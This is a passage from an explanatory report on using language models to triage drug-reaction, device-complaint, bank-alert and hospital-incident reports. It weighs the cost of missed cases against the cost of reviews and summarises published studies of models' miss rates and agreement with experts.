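So far every miss has counted as equally bad. In Elkan's credit card example, the loss from a miss depends on the size of the payment. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while refusing a legitimate one annoys a customer, which Elkan counts as a $20 loss. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. With these figures, the card company should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $5,000 payment if it is above about 2.3%. A bank could likewise set a lower threshold for escalating alerts about larger sums.

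Severity often has several levels, so a model can be wrong by one level or more. Suppose a device maker sorts complaints into four levels and assigns a loss, again measured in reviews, to each combination of rating and true severity. The numbers below are invented. Higher ratings add more to the loss from handling because they take up senior staff.

| Model's rating | Actually routine | Actually a malfunction | Actually a serious injury | Actually a death |
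|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Routine** | 0 | 300 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| **Malfunction** | 1 | 1 | 200 | 3,000 |
| **Serious injury** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 300 |
| **Death** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Rating a death as a serious injury carries a penalty of only 300, because a specialist will soon read the complaint and correct the rating. Rating it as a malfunction carries a penalty of 3,000, because the complaint may wait among hundreds of others about broken displays and flat batteries.

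Elkan's general rule is to multiply each cost in a row by the probability of that column, add them up, and choose the row with the lowest total. Take a complaint that is 90% likely to be routine, 8% a malfunction, 1.5% a serious injury and 0.5% a death. The totals are 104 for routine, 19 for malfunction, 4.5 for serious injury and 10 for death. The maker should therefore treat the complaint as a serious injury, even though it is 60 times more likely to be routine than to be a serious injury.

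Counting all under-triage alike hides how severe the errors are. In their test on patients' messages, Zhou and Li counted severe under-triage, an error of two or more levels, separately. A simple word-counting classifier and one of the language models rated similar shares of all messages too low, 11.0% and 10.7%, but the classifier rated 7 of the 26 emergencies at least two levels too low, while the language model rated none that low.

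### How needless escalations cause harm

If L is high enough, the rule leads to escalating almost everything. That would be sensible if r stayed the same however many reports the specialists received, but their time is limited.

Suppose a model escalates 100 reports a day and the specialists can review 90, in order of arrival. The backlog grows by ten reports a day. After 135 days it holds 1,350 reports, which is 15 days' work, so a new report waits that long before anyone reads it. US law allows only 15 days for reporting a serious and unexpected drug reaction, so the company now reports every such reaction late, even though the model hasn't missed any. If the company then hires enough people to review 110 reports a day, it needs another 135 days to clear the backlog.

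In such a queue, each needless escalation adds about 16 minutes to the wait of every report behind it. The downside of a review therefore includes delaying other reports, some of which are serious. Reviewing the most urgent reports first would protect many of the serious ones, but only if the model has rated them correctly.

The same backlog has a different legal effect in a bank. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, the 30-day filing period begins only after a review has found the activity suspicious. A filing is therefore not overdue while the alert is unread, although the bank should finish its review within a reasonable time, and the customer can keep moving money in the meantime.

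Reviewers who see mostly trivial reports may also become worse at noticing serious ones, because of the prevalence effect. Lowering the threshold can then reduce the number of serious cases they find. Suppose the model escalates 475 serious cases and specialists overlook 10% of them and find about 428. If a lower threshold raises the number escalated to 490, but the extra workload raises the share overlooked to 14%, the specialists find only 421. These percentages are invented, and the effect among drug-safety or bank staff could be much larger or smaller.

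In banking, needless escalations can also lead to defensive filing, or reporting a customer mainly to protect the bank. In *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators' New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports*, Rusch (2025) notes that US authorities have repeatedly fined institutions for filing late or not at all, while many in the industry complain about the burden and doubt the reports' value. The law also protects banks from civil liability for the reports they file, including voluntary ones (FFIEC). An investigator with a doubtful case therefore has good reason to file. The extra report does the bank little harm, but law enforcement has to sort through it.

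Needless escalations also burden innocent customers. Allen and Hatfield point out that in sanctions screening, where banks compare customers and payments with official lists, false positives lead to manual reviews that slow down transactions.

### When the number of reviews is fixed

Many organisations can't hire enough specialists to review every report above the threshold, so they rank the reports and review as many as they can. The number of staff then determines the cut-off. If some misses do more harm than others, they should rank by p × L, the probability that a report is a case times the loss from missing it, instead of by p alone. If review times vary too, they should divide by the review time. A report with a 0.5% chance of being a case with a loss equal to 10,000 reviews has an expected loss of 50 reviews. It should come before a report with a 2% chance of being a case with a loss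 equal to 100 reviews, because that report's expected loss is 2.

A fixed cut-off still implies a limit on how bad a miss is compared with a review. If the first report below the cut-off has a probability p of being serious, leaving it unread makes sense only if a miss is less than 1/p times as bad as having to review one more report. When p is 1%, the limit is 100 times. A company that thinks a miss is worse than that has too few reviewers or too weak a model.

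From 2009 to 2014, U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the United States, limited the number of alerts from its monitoring software to what its staff could handle, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. The software used fixed queries, not a language model, but staffing limits can distort the cut-off in any ranked queue. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives suspicious activity reports, adds in *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) that the bank had 22 queries and capped the six that produced the most alerts. In 2012 the bank had 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets.

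The bank's staff regularly investigated a sample of the transactions just below the thresholds, so the bank knew what it was missing. In November 2011 they concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50% of the sampled transactions had led to a suspicious activity report. By the r/L rule, ignoring such transactions makes sense only if the loss from a missed report is less than twice the cost of a review. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012 instead.

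When the bank later re-examined six months of transactions, it generated 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 reports, about one for every 11 alerts. That share is much lower than 50%, probably in part because the second exercise went further down the ranking. Among dismissed reports, those just below the cut-off are usually the most likely to be serious, so an average over all of them understates what one more reviewer would find. Even at one in 11, though, the bank had acted as if missing a report were less bad than doing 11 or 12 more reviews.

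U.S. Bank's parent company agreed to pay $528 million, and the bank owed FinCEN another $70 million. The total is about $282,000 for each of the 2,121 late reports. This figure is not a sound estimate of L, because the penalties covered several years of wilful violations, including hiding the caps from the regulator, and the 2,121 reports came from only six months. FinCEN also penalised one of the bank's officials personally, after subordinates and regulators had warned that the cap was "dangerous and ill-advised".

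### Can anyone put a price on a miss?

A compliance lawyer could reject the whole calculation. The drug rule's deadline applies to every serious and unexpected reaction, and reporting 95% of them on time does not excuse a company from reporting the rest. It also seems indecent to say that a patient's death is worth some number of reviews.

For banks, the legal half of this objection is weak. FFIEC accepts in its examiners' manual that a bank cannot detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. If a bank has a sound process, follows it and decides not to file, FFIEC tells examiners not to criticise the decision unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. Under a rule proposed in April 2026, FinCEN (2026) would go further. If a bank's programme is properly designed, FinCEN would take major action over how the bank runs it only for "significant or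 systemic" failures. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve proposed the same focus in July.

This tolerance has limits. Under FinCEN's proposal, a bank would not have a reasonably designed programme if its own tests showed that an activity was high-risk but it kept treating the activity as low-risk. U.S. Bank's conduct comes close to this description. FinCEN also still imposes large fines for wilful violations. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act.

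The lawyer's argument is stronger for medicines and devices, because those rules contain no similar allowance. If a company dismisses a report that a model gave a 0.02% chance of being serious, and the case later proves reportable, the company's filing is still late even if the calculation was correct. The r/L rule can help a company decide where to use its specialists, but it is not a legal defence.

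An organisation that rejects the calculation will still miss serious cases, because specialists, keyword filters and fixed rules such as U.S. Bank's miss them too. A fair evaluation compares the cases an organisation would miss with the model to those it would miss without it, given the same staff.

A company also can't avoid weighing a death against staff time by treating the loss as infinite. Almost any report has some tiny chance of concerning a death that the writer failed to mention, so if L is infinite, the threshold is zero and specialists must read all 100,000 reports. If there are too few specialists, the reports will queue, and one about a death may be near the end. A company can still require people to read every report that mentions a death, whatever its score, but it needs a threshold for the others. Choosing 1% means accepting that a miss is no worse than 100 reviews, or about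 17 hours of work at ten minutes each. Managers may find that figure uncomfortable, but having it lets them discuss whether it is right.

The company choosing L does not bear most of the harm from a missed case. If a drug maker counts only its own expected fines, it may set L very low, because a regulator may never learn of an isolated miss. For patients, the harm depends on what an earlier report would have changed. Reporting one more case of a well-known reaction may change nothing, while reporting the first sign of a contaminated batch could prevent many injuries, and the model has to sort both before anyone knows which is which. A single average for L will therefore be too low for the reports that matter most. It is safer to base L on the harm to patients, with a higher value for reactions or faults the company has not seen before, and to have medical staff choose these values instead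 of the team that pays for the reviews.

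## Drug safety reports

A serious drug reaction can be missed at any of four decisions: whether a message is a valid report, whether the reaction is serious in the legal sense, whether the drug's label already lists it, and whether the drug probably caused it. Researchers have tested language models on only the last three, most often on causality.

| Decision | Answer that loses the case | What happens then |
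|---|---|---|
| **Is this a valid report?** | A wrong "no" | The company never creates a case, so no later step can catch the mistake |
| **Is the reaction serious?** | A wrong "no" | The case waits for a periodic report or, if it comes from abroad, may never reach FDA |
| **Is it already on the label?** | A wrong "yes" | The case waits in the same way, even if the company knows it is serious |
| **Did the drug probably cause it?** | A wrong "no" | The case stays on file but counts for little in the search for new risks |

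A company cannot skip a report because it gave the case a low causality rating, since the US rule covers adverse events whatever their cause. The rating matters later, when companies and regulators look for patterns among the cases they think a drug may have caused.

Errors at the first three decisions add up. If a model handles 95% of serious and unexpected cases correctly at each step, and its errors are independent, it will lose or delay about 14% of them (1 − 0.95³). Published tests usually cover one decision at a time, so even a good result reflects only part of the risk.

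### Is it a valid report?

Few tests published since 2025 give a sensitivity for legal seriousness, and tests of validity are even rarer. In *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026) reviewed 83 studies published between January 2022 and March 2026 and sorted them into groups such as clinical notes, social media, literature screening and drug labels. None of the groups covers whether an incoming message meets the four minimum criteria for a case.

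The closest evidence comes from models that look for adverse events in other kinds of text. In the GSK test described earlier, Glaser and colleagues found that a model recognised all 25 abstracts that contained an adverse event. Kim and colleagues describe a system that searched hospital records for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, with a sensitivity of 87.5–100% and a specificity of 94.9–98.9%. Looking for one known condition is easier than judging whatever a patient writes about. These tests also would not detect cases where a model finds the event and the drug in a message but wrongly decides that the patient is not identifiable.

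Some models err in the safer direction by over-reporting. According to Kim and colleagues, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude often reported drug interactions that were absent from the reference standard, which creates extra work but does not cause missed cases. But the evidence as a whole is weak. Two reviewers independently judged the evaluation design to be at high risk of bias in 70% and 76% of the 83 studies.

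### Is the reaction serious?

The best evidence on seriousness comes from the Swedish Medical Products Agency. People reporting a drug reaction tick boxes for outcomes such as death or hospitalisation, and staff use the answers to decide which reports to process first. Some people leave the relevant box empty, so their serious reports wait longer than they should. Staff had a list of words and word fragments for finding such reports without a model.

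Bergman, Dürlich and colleagues (2023), in *BERT based natural language processing for triage of adverse drug reaction reports*, trained language models to predict whether a case was legally serious, using only the free text and the listed reactions. The best model was AER-BERT, a version of the early language model BERT trained further on the agency's old reports.

A follow-up study, *Explainability for NLP in Pharmacovigilance* (Dürlich, Bergman and colleagues, 2025), trained four models on about 12,000 reports from 2017 to 2020 and tested them on 3,443 reports from 2021. The agency's assessors had recorded 1,170 of the test reports as serious. The table gives both error rates and approximate counts calculated from them.

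| Model | Serious cases missed | Other reports flagged as serious |
|---|---|---|
| **KB-BERT** (general Swedish text) | 41.7% (488) | 6.0% (136) |
| **SweDeClin-BERT** (clinical text) | 48.8% (571) | 3.3% (75) |
| **AER-BERT** (old safety reports) | 38.8% (454) | 5.7% (130) |
| **GPT-SW3** (general text) | 34.7% (406) | 9.1% (207) |

All four models had an accuracy of 81–83%, but the worst missed 165 more of the serious cases than the best. About a third of the reports were serious, far more than the 0.5% in the earlier example, so the test measures the miss rates well. The margin of error for GPT-SW3's miss rate is about three percentage points.

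These miss rates are much too high for a model that closes reports by itself. GPT-SW3 would dismiss about 2,470 of the test reports, and one in six of those was recorded as serious. Dismissing them unread would make sense only if missing one serious report were less bad than having to review about six reports. A lower threshold would reduce the misses, but the paper gives only one pair of error rates per model, so it is unknown how many needless escalations this would add. The models are also tiny by current standards (GPT-SW3 has 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training), and a current model might do much better.

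The agency could safely use even a weak model to check the boxes by moving a report up the queue if either the reporter or the model marks it as serious, because the model could then not move any report down. The model's value would depend on how many serious reports with wrongly unticked boxes it found. The overall sensitivity does not measure this, because it also includes serious reports whose boxes were ticked correctly.

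The recorded labels are unreliable too. A European guideline tells assessors not to downgrade a report that the reporter called serious, even if they find nothing in it that meets the criteria. Dürlich and colleagues therefore asked an assessor to relabel 345 reports that both GPT-SW3 and SweDeClin-BERT had apparently got wrong. The assessor changed more than half of the labels among both the apparent misses and the apparent false alarms.

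Many of the apparent misses were therefore reports whose text described nothing serious. They still count as serious under the guideline, but a model cannot detect this without the boxes. If half of GPT-SW3's 406 misses were such reports, one in 12 of its dismissals would be a real miss instead of one in six. The relabelled false alarms are more worrying, because the agency had recorded those reports as non-serious and its own assessor judged them serious on a second reading. Serious cases that both the models and the record had classed as non-serious went undetected.

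The models' sensitivity was also more than 20% lower for reports from patients and other consumers than for reports from healthcare workers, and the gap remained after the relabelling. Healthcare workers tend to write briefly and in medical terms, while consumers describe how the reaction affected their daily lives. Some of the phrases that pushed the models towards "non-serious" were headings and standard answers from the reporting form, such as "reaction not treated", which appeared almost only in consumer reports. A company that receives most of its reports from patients should therefore expect a miss rate above the overall figures.

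The paper's definition of seriousness does not mention the "important medical events" that the US rule includes, and the study gives no separate result for them. Those are probably the hardest cases for a model, because the text may contain no word like "hospital" or "died".

### Is it already on the label?

Abate, Poncato and colleagues (2025), in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports*, tested GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 150 US reports of myocarditis or pericarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle or its lining) after COVID-19 vaccination. GPT-3.5 failed to recognise this well-documented reaction as a known one in 6.7% of the reports, and Gemini failed to do so in 13.3%.

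If the model fails to recognise a known reaction, the company treats the reaction as unexpected when it sets the reporting deadline, so it reports the reaction sooner than it has to. When the company judges causality, the same error makes the vaccine look less likely to be the cause. A developer who uses one answer for both purposes therefore can't make it err on the safe side for both.

Both models answered from memory. Looking up the label should work better. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) describes a system that does this. It searches the US label for the exact name of the reaction and, if it finds no match, uses a language model to judge whether the reaction is medically related to one on the label. Its scores on this question agreed with human experts' scores for 89.3%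 of drug-reaction pairs, short of the target of more than 95% that Lopez and colleagues had set in advance. They do not report how many of the errors went in each direction.

"Medically related" is also the wrong test for the reporting deadline. A model would probably call hepatitis and the death of liver tissue related, but a label that lists only hepatitis does not cover tissue death. A company that relied on the model's answer would hold a case due within 15 days until the periodic report. Lopez and colleagues designed the step for judging causality, where a loose match is more reasonable.

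### Did the drug cause it?

Assessors usually rate causality on a standard scale. The World Health Organization's scale, developed with the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, runs from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely", and has two more categories for cases that lack information. The Naranjo scale adds up points from ten questions, such as whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug and whether something else could explain it. A total of 0 or less means "doubtful", 1–4 "possible", 5–8 "probable" and 9 or more "definite".

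*Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the first scale. Three experts rated each of the 337 pairs of drug and reaction in 55 cases from the FDA's database. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller version of each then rated every pair five times under six styles of prompt.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller Gemini model, gave the best results on most measures when it reasoned step by step and compared several attempts. It agreed with the experts 80.4% of the time. Its errors were concentrated in the middle of the scale. The experts rated 39 pairs "possible", and the model rated each of these five times, for a total of 195 ratings. It chose "unlikely" 79 times (40.5%), "probable" 62 times (31.8%) and "possible" only 54 times.

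By calculation from the published error rates, a company that dismissed every pair this model called "unlikely" would dismiss about 17% of the ratings for pairs that the experts considered at least "possible". About 34 of these 113 misses would involve drugs that the experts considered a probable or certain cause. The company would also needlessly keep 9.5% of the ratings for pairs that the experts called "unlikely".

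The share of whole reports lost would probably be lower. Ha and colleagues chose cases with up to 11 drugs, most of them unrelated to the reaction. If the model dismisses one suspect drug but rates another in the same report "probable", a specialist will still read the report, though perhaps with the wrong drug in mind.

Ha and colleagues suggest using models for preliminary triage and having experts carefully review the cases that a model rates "possible". In their data, this would not protect the cases most at risk, because a reviewer who opened only the "possible" group would not see the 79 ratings that were downgraded to "unlikely".

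MARCA, the system that looks up labels, uses the Naranjo scale. It divides the work among four language-model agents, which search the literature, check the label, decide whether the reaction is something a doctor can observe or measure, and write an assessment of the case. The agents use Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. Lopez and colleagues tested the system on 215 FDA reports containing 1,562 drug-reaction pairs, and its final categories matched the experts' for 79.4% of the pairs.

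When MARCA and the experts disagreed, MARCA again usually rated the pair lower. Of the 685 pairs that the experts rated "possible", MARCA's scores put 195 in "doubtful" and only 20 in "probable". A company that dismissed every pair MARCA rated "doubtful" would miss 28% of those that the experts rated higher, and needlessly keep 12% of those that the experts rated "doubtful". Most of the difference came from the question about other possible causes, on which MARCA scored lower than the experts for 205 pairs and higher for 23. A difference of one point can be enough to get a case dismissed, because the average totals, 0.48 for MARCA and 0.74 for the experts, were close to the border between "doubtful" and "possible".

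These figures describe a system that was only partly automatic, because a junior assessor read the agents' explanations and chose the scores. The same person had apparently drafted the experts' scores, which would tend to make the two sets more alike. A single report also supplied 371 of the 1,562 pairs, so one unusual patient had a large influence on the result.

In the vaccine study, many of the downgrades were errors of logic. Abate and colleagues gave the models a World Health Organization flowchart. At one step, the assessor decides whether a reaction with a plausible link to the vaccine also began within a plausible time. If it did, the assessor should stop and record that the case is consistent with the vaccine as the cause. In 65 of the 150 reports, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "yes" at this step and then gave a different final rating, such as "indeterminate" or "inconsistent". GPT-3.5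 contradicted its own answers in only 12 reports, five of them in this way.

More than two-thirds of the patients in these reports needed hospital care, so the downgrades affected serious cases. Both models are now obsolete. Developers can prevent this particular error by using ordinary software to calculate the final rating from the answers. The Naranjo studies avoid it by adding up the points separately.

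A model can also rate causality higher than experts do. *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 with experts on 723 FDA cases, again using the Naranjo scale. The model's total score averaged 2.88, and the experts' averaged 2.51. On the question about timing, the experts gave 99% of the cases no points because treatment dates were missing, while the model often inferred from the context that the timing fitted and gave two points. The model was stricter about objective evidence, giving no point in 247 cases where the experts gave one.

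The studies by Heckmann and colleagues and by the MARCA team used the same scale and database and had a researcher in common, Sessa, but their average errors went in opposite directions. The direction seems to depend on details such as the choice of model, the prompt and the treatment of missing dates. Even if another system erred on the safe side, a company can't assume that its own will, and it has to check again after changing any of these details.

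Better answers to individual questions do not guarantee better final ratings. On every question, GPT-5.2 agreed with experts more often than the best model in an earlier study, *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*. But its final category matched the experts' in only 45.0% of cases, compared with 63.3% for the earlier model, because its errors on timing and objective evidence shifted the totals.

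Heckmann and colleagues raised the model's agreement with experts from 45.0% to 72.0% on a sample of 100 cases by adjusting its temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary. No single temperature worked best, so the gain came from choosing one for each case based on agreement with the experts' answers. A company would not have those answers for a new report, so the 72.0% is not a realistic estimate of how the model would perform in use.

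### How often human experts disagree

All these comparisons treat human ratings as correct, but experts also disagree with each other. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 if two or more raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Heckmann and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Arimone and colleagues in which five senior experts judged causality for 31 drug-reaction pairs. Their kappa was 0.05, barely better than chance.

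Training can greatly improve agreement between experts. The three experts in Ha and colleagues' study had a kappa below 0.50 in a first trial. After discussing their differences, they reached 0.641 in a second trial and 0.762 in the main study. In the vaccine study, two experts gave the same answer in 94% of cases on the median question. However, that study covered only one well-known reaction, and percent agreement is usually higher than kappa because it includes agreement by chance.

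There is less evidence on seriousness. The Swedish relabelling covered only reports that two models had apparently got wrong, so it is not a fair estimate of how often assessors disagree. Bergman and colleagues describe their classifier's performance as close to human level. If the miss rates in the later test are also close to human level, assessors who see only the text must often disagree with the agency's records too.

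To know whether a model is as good as its staff, a company has to measure both on the same reports. It should have several people label the reports independently and count how often each person, and the model, calls a case non-serious when most of the others call it serious.

### The case for less human review

The FDA's database received more than two million reports in 2025, compared with about 780,000 in 2011. Heckmann and colleagues argue that nobody should expect a model to match one panel of experts perfectly when senior experts disagree so much. They suggest asking whether a model is good enough for a first pass, in which it handles clear-cut cases and refers ambiguous ones to a person.

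*Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this view. The researchers asked models to name the drug most likely to have caused the reaction in 45 FDA cases. In 87–92% of cases, versions of ChatGPT and Gemini chose a drug that the experts also suspected. Pharmacy students did so in 87%, and the suspect named in the original report was right in only 78%. FDA's data therefore contain many errors of this kind, and a model could correct some of them.

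The experts named two or more suspect drugs in 28 of the 45 cases, and any of them counted as a correct answer, which made the task easier. The models could name only one drug, so they left out at least one suspect in each of those 28 cases. In a search for new risks, those cases would be missing from the counts for the omitted drugs.

Most of the researchers who ran these tests want people to make the final decision. Ha and colleagues consider the models unsuitable for independent decisions. Abate and colleagues and Lopez and colleagues recommend them only as support for experts, and Kim and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their 83 studies.

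Disagreement among experts is a good reason not to treat one expert's rating as the truth, but a model's misses can still cause harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings were more consistent across five runs (kappa 0.915) than the experts' ratings were with one another. A second expert is therefore more likely to catch a colleague's mistake than a second run of the same model is to reveal an error in the first.

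The proposal for a first pass also depends on the model recognising which cases are clear-cut. In Ha and colleagues' study, a rating of "unlikely" looked clear-cut and was right 89% of the time. The other 11% included two-fifths of the ratings for pairs that the experts had found ambiguous, which are the cases that most need a person under this proposal.

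## Device complaints and hospital incident reports

Whether a drug reaction is serious depends mostly on what happened to the patient. But when a device malfunctions without hurting anyone, a model has to judge whether the malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again.

### Malfunctions that hurt nobody

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, describe two examples from MAUDE, FDA's public database of device reports. In both, a software platform that hospital staff used to watch patients' heart monitors remotely failed to send emergency alerts to the people who should have received them. Neither failure led to severe harm, but a recurrence could be fatal, because nobody might come while a patient's heart was stopping.

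A device complaint describes what broke, but often not who depends on the device. The model has to infer which patients use it, whether staff would notice the failure some other way, and how soon a patient would come to harm if they didn't. A nurse who has worked with the device may know all this without thinking about it.

Device makers sent the FDA about 4.4 million reports between September 2019 and December 2022. By the counts in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), about 65% of these concerned malfunctions rather than injuries or deaths. A model that dismissed every complaint without an injury would have dismissed most of them.

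A model could also mistake "user error" for a reason to close the file. Babic and colleagues list it among the causes that can make an event reportable. They also describe a patient whose heart scan analysis came back negative, but who later had serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The maker traced the wrong result to an analyst's mistake and reported an injury. Babic and colleagues consider the injury label inaccurate because the software was not at fault, but the maker may well have been right, since the reporting rule is not limited to technical faults.

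### Grading reports that makers had already filed

In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could classify real device reports. They gave GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, the text of 1,841 reports about AI-enabled devices, along with FDA's coding instructions. The model labeled each event a death, a serious injury or a malfunction without seeing the device maker's label. Its label differed from the maker's in 119 reports, or 6.5%.

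Two data scientists and two regulatory experts then compared the labels on a sample of reports, without knowing which label came from the model. When they had a preference, they chose the model's label 88% of the time. That percentage is based on only about 46 reports, so the 95% confidence interval is about 75% to 94%. Li and colleagues count another 44 reports as ties, but the model and the maker had apparently already agreed on these.

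Li and colleagues also had two language models judge all 119 disagreements. GPT-4.1 chose its own label in 86% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose GPT-4.1's label in 67%. Li and colleagues call these rates similar to the human rate, but Claude preferred the maker's label in 39 reports, compared with 17 for GPT-4.1.

Six of the disagreements involved a death. In one, a 78-year-old woman with a suspected stroke was having an MRI scan and could not understand what the staff said. She kept moving her head, so a technician went in to ask her to lie still and found that she had vomited and was not breathing. She died. According to the report, staff could not see that she was in distress because of the coil around her head and the position of the surveillance camera. The manufacturer had labelled the event an injury. GPT-4.1 labelled it a death, and all four annotators agreed with the model.

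In the other five reports, GPT-4.1 changed a death to a less severe label. All four annotators agreed with three of these changes, and most agreed with the other two. Many of the reports stated that the device was unlikely to have contributed. According to *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (2021), FDA requires the death label if the device may have contributed or if the cause of death is unknown. The annotators may be right, but lowering a death label is riskier than raising an injury label, and the 88% figure counts both changes equally.

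The text the model relies on usually comes from the device's maker, which has an interest in how the report is classified. Muaz, Janjua and colleagues (2026) note in *A Framework for LLM-Guided and ISO 5338-Aligned Data Engineering* that makers' regulatory staff use hedged language that avoids naming a cause, to protect the company from liability. If a maker wrongly writes that its device played no part in a death, a model that relies on the text will repeat the mistake.

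The study by Li and colleagues cannot show how often a model would miss a reportable complaint. Makers had already filed all 1,841 reports, and GPT-4.1 had no label for an event that needed no report. "Malfunction" was the label for everything that was neither a death nor a serious injury. A wrong label could lead to under-triage but could not close a report. To measure misses, researchers would need the complaints that makers decided not to report, which makers keep in their own files.

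The reports were probably also easier to grade than new complaints. Their text included the maker's account, which may contain the results of an investigation that has not begun when a complaint arrives. They may also cover few kinds of fault. In an earlier set of 943 reports on AI devices, Babic and colleagues found that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98%.

### Faults that show only as a pattern

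Makers also give each report one or more codes from an international list to describe what went wrong, such as "defective component". These codes help makers and FDA notice recurring faults, and a trend can itself trigger the faster 5-day report. If similar complaints receive different codes, makers and FDA may miss the trend even though staff have read every complaint.

GPT-4.1 agreed with the makers much less often on these codes than on the severity labels. Li and colleagues found that it chose different codes in more than 80% of the reports. The annotators preferred its codes in 74% of the disagreements they judged, but both codes were sometimes defensible. For example, many reports described an ultrasound probe with a faulty component that distorted the image. The maker tended to code these as "poor quality image" and the model as "defective component". A company that switched from one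 code to the other halfway through the year would still split one trend into two smaller ones.

Muaz and colleagues found a similar result with a different model, Gemini Flash 3. They gave it the text of 2,899 reports without the codes on file. Its code for the device problem differed from the filed one in 40% of reports, and its code for the effect on the patient differed in 58%, even though codes only had to agree at the middle of three levels of detail to count as a match. They attributed the differences mostly to the device makers' hedged writing, and to a lesser extent to coding errors.

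They then removed the disputed reports and tested another model, GPT-OSS-120B, on the rest, where the right code should have been clearest. It chose the correct broad category of device problem in only 59% of reports and the exact code in 36%. Each prompt contained five reports and a list of 1,522 codes, so a system that searched the list first might do better.

Models do even worse on rare problems. *MADE* (Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on FDA device reports with 1,154 possible labels. For labels that appeared in more than 1% of the training reports, the best model had an F1 score of 0.74. For labels that appeared in fewer than 0.01%, the best score was 0.34, by GPT-5. A standard measure of calibration error was below 1% for many of the rarer labels even though the models often missed them, for the same reason that accuracy looks high when serious cases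 are rare.

Even the 0.34 figure doesn't cover new kinds of fault, because Agarwal and colleagues removed labels with fewer than five examples and any label introduced after 2023. They also note that nobody has formally checked how consistently coders apply the labels, so some apparent errors may be labeling errors.

### Incident reports in hospitals

Hospitals also have to triage reports from their own staff. When a nurse reports an incident, safety specialists decide whether state law requires the hospital to notify the authorities. Minnesota lists 29 reportable events, including certain medication errors, electric shocks and suicides. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 5,074 invented cases based on this list.

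The researchers first broke each rule down into the conditions that make an event reportable or exempt. A language model drafted these conditions and people checked them. GPT-5.2 then invented facts that met a given set of conditions and wrote an incident report around them, borrowing details and style from real Japanese reports. Each case therefore had a known correct answer, so nobody had to label thousands of reports afterwards.

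In one case, a patient's record showed an electrical abnormality in the heart, and the ordering system warned against giving the drug promethazine. Staff gave it anyway, and about ten minutes later the patient's heart stopped. The patient survived but spent three days on a ventilator. Minnesota's guidance excludes reactions that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, but this event is reportable because the hospital could have known of the danger. A second version of the report leaves out whether anyone knew of the risk, so a reader would have to ask before deciding whether the event is reportable.

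The test contains three kinds of case:

- 3,455 complete cases, in which the report contains every fact needed for a decision;
- 1,362 cases with a missing fact, which the model can request from a second model that plays the role of the patient's records;
- 257 ambiguous cases, in which all the facts are known but Minnesota's rules are silent or contradictory, so the correct answer is "uncertain" and a person should decide.

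Han and colleagues tested 15 models. The table shows six of them, including MedGemma, which Google trained on medical text. The first three columns of figures give the share of correct answers, and the last two give errors that could lead to misses.

| Model | Complete | Missing a fact | Ambiguous | Ambiguous cases called non-reportable | Reportable cases not called reportable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
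| **GPT-5.5** | 97.8% | 91.9% | 66.5% | 2 (0.8%) | 1.3% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 98.6% | 92.4% | 65.4% | 28 (10.9%) | 2.9% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 95.8% | 89.9% | 56.8% | 8 (3.1%) | 3.3% |
| **GPT-5** | 97.0% | 88.7% | 7.8% | 51 (19.8%) | 5.0% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 88.8% | 67.9% | 6.2% | 47 (18.3%) | 18.3% |
| **MedGemma 27B** | 60.3% | 38.0% | 0.0% | 2 (0.8%) | 3.8% |

All 15 models wrongly called more cases reportable than they missed. The published rates imply that about 1,500 of the 5,074 cases are reportable. GPT-5.5 missed about 20 of these and wrongly called about 250 other cases reportable, including 83 ambiguous ones. GPT-5 missed about 75 and wrongly called about 360 others reportable.

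The last column slightly overstates the misses because it counts "uncertain" as a failure, even though that answer sends the case to a person. GPT-5.5 answered "uncertain" on only about one unambiguous case, so its miss rate on reportable cases is close to 1.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 gave that answer on about 108 unambiguous cases. If many of those were reportable, its miss rate is well below 3.3%. GPT-OSS-120B answered "uncertain" too rarely to change its rate much, and it missed at least 15% of reportable cases.

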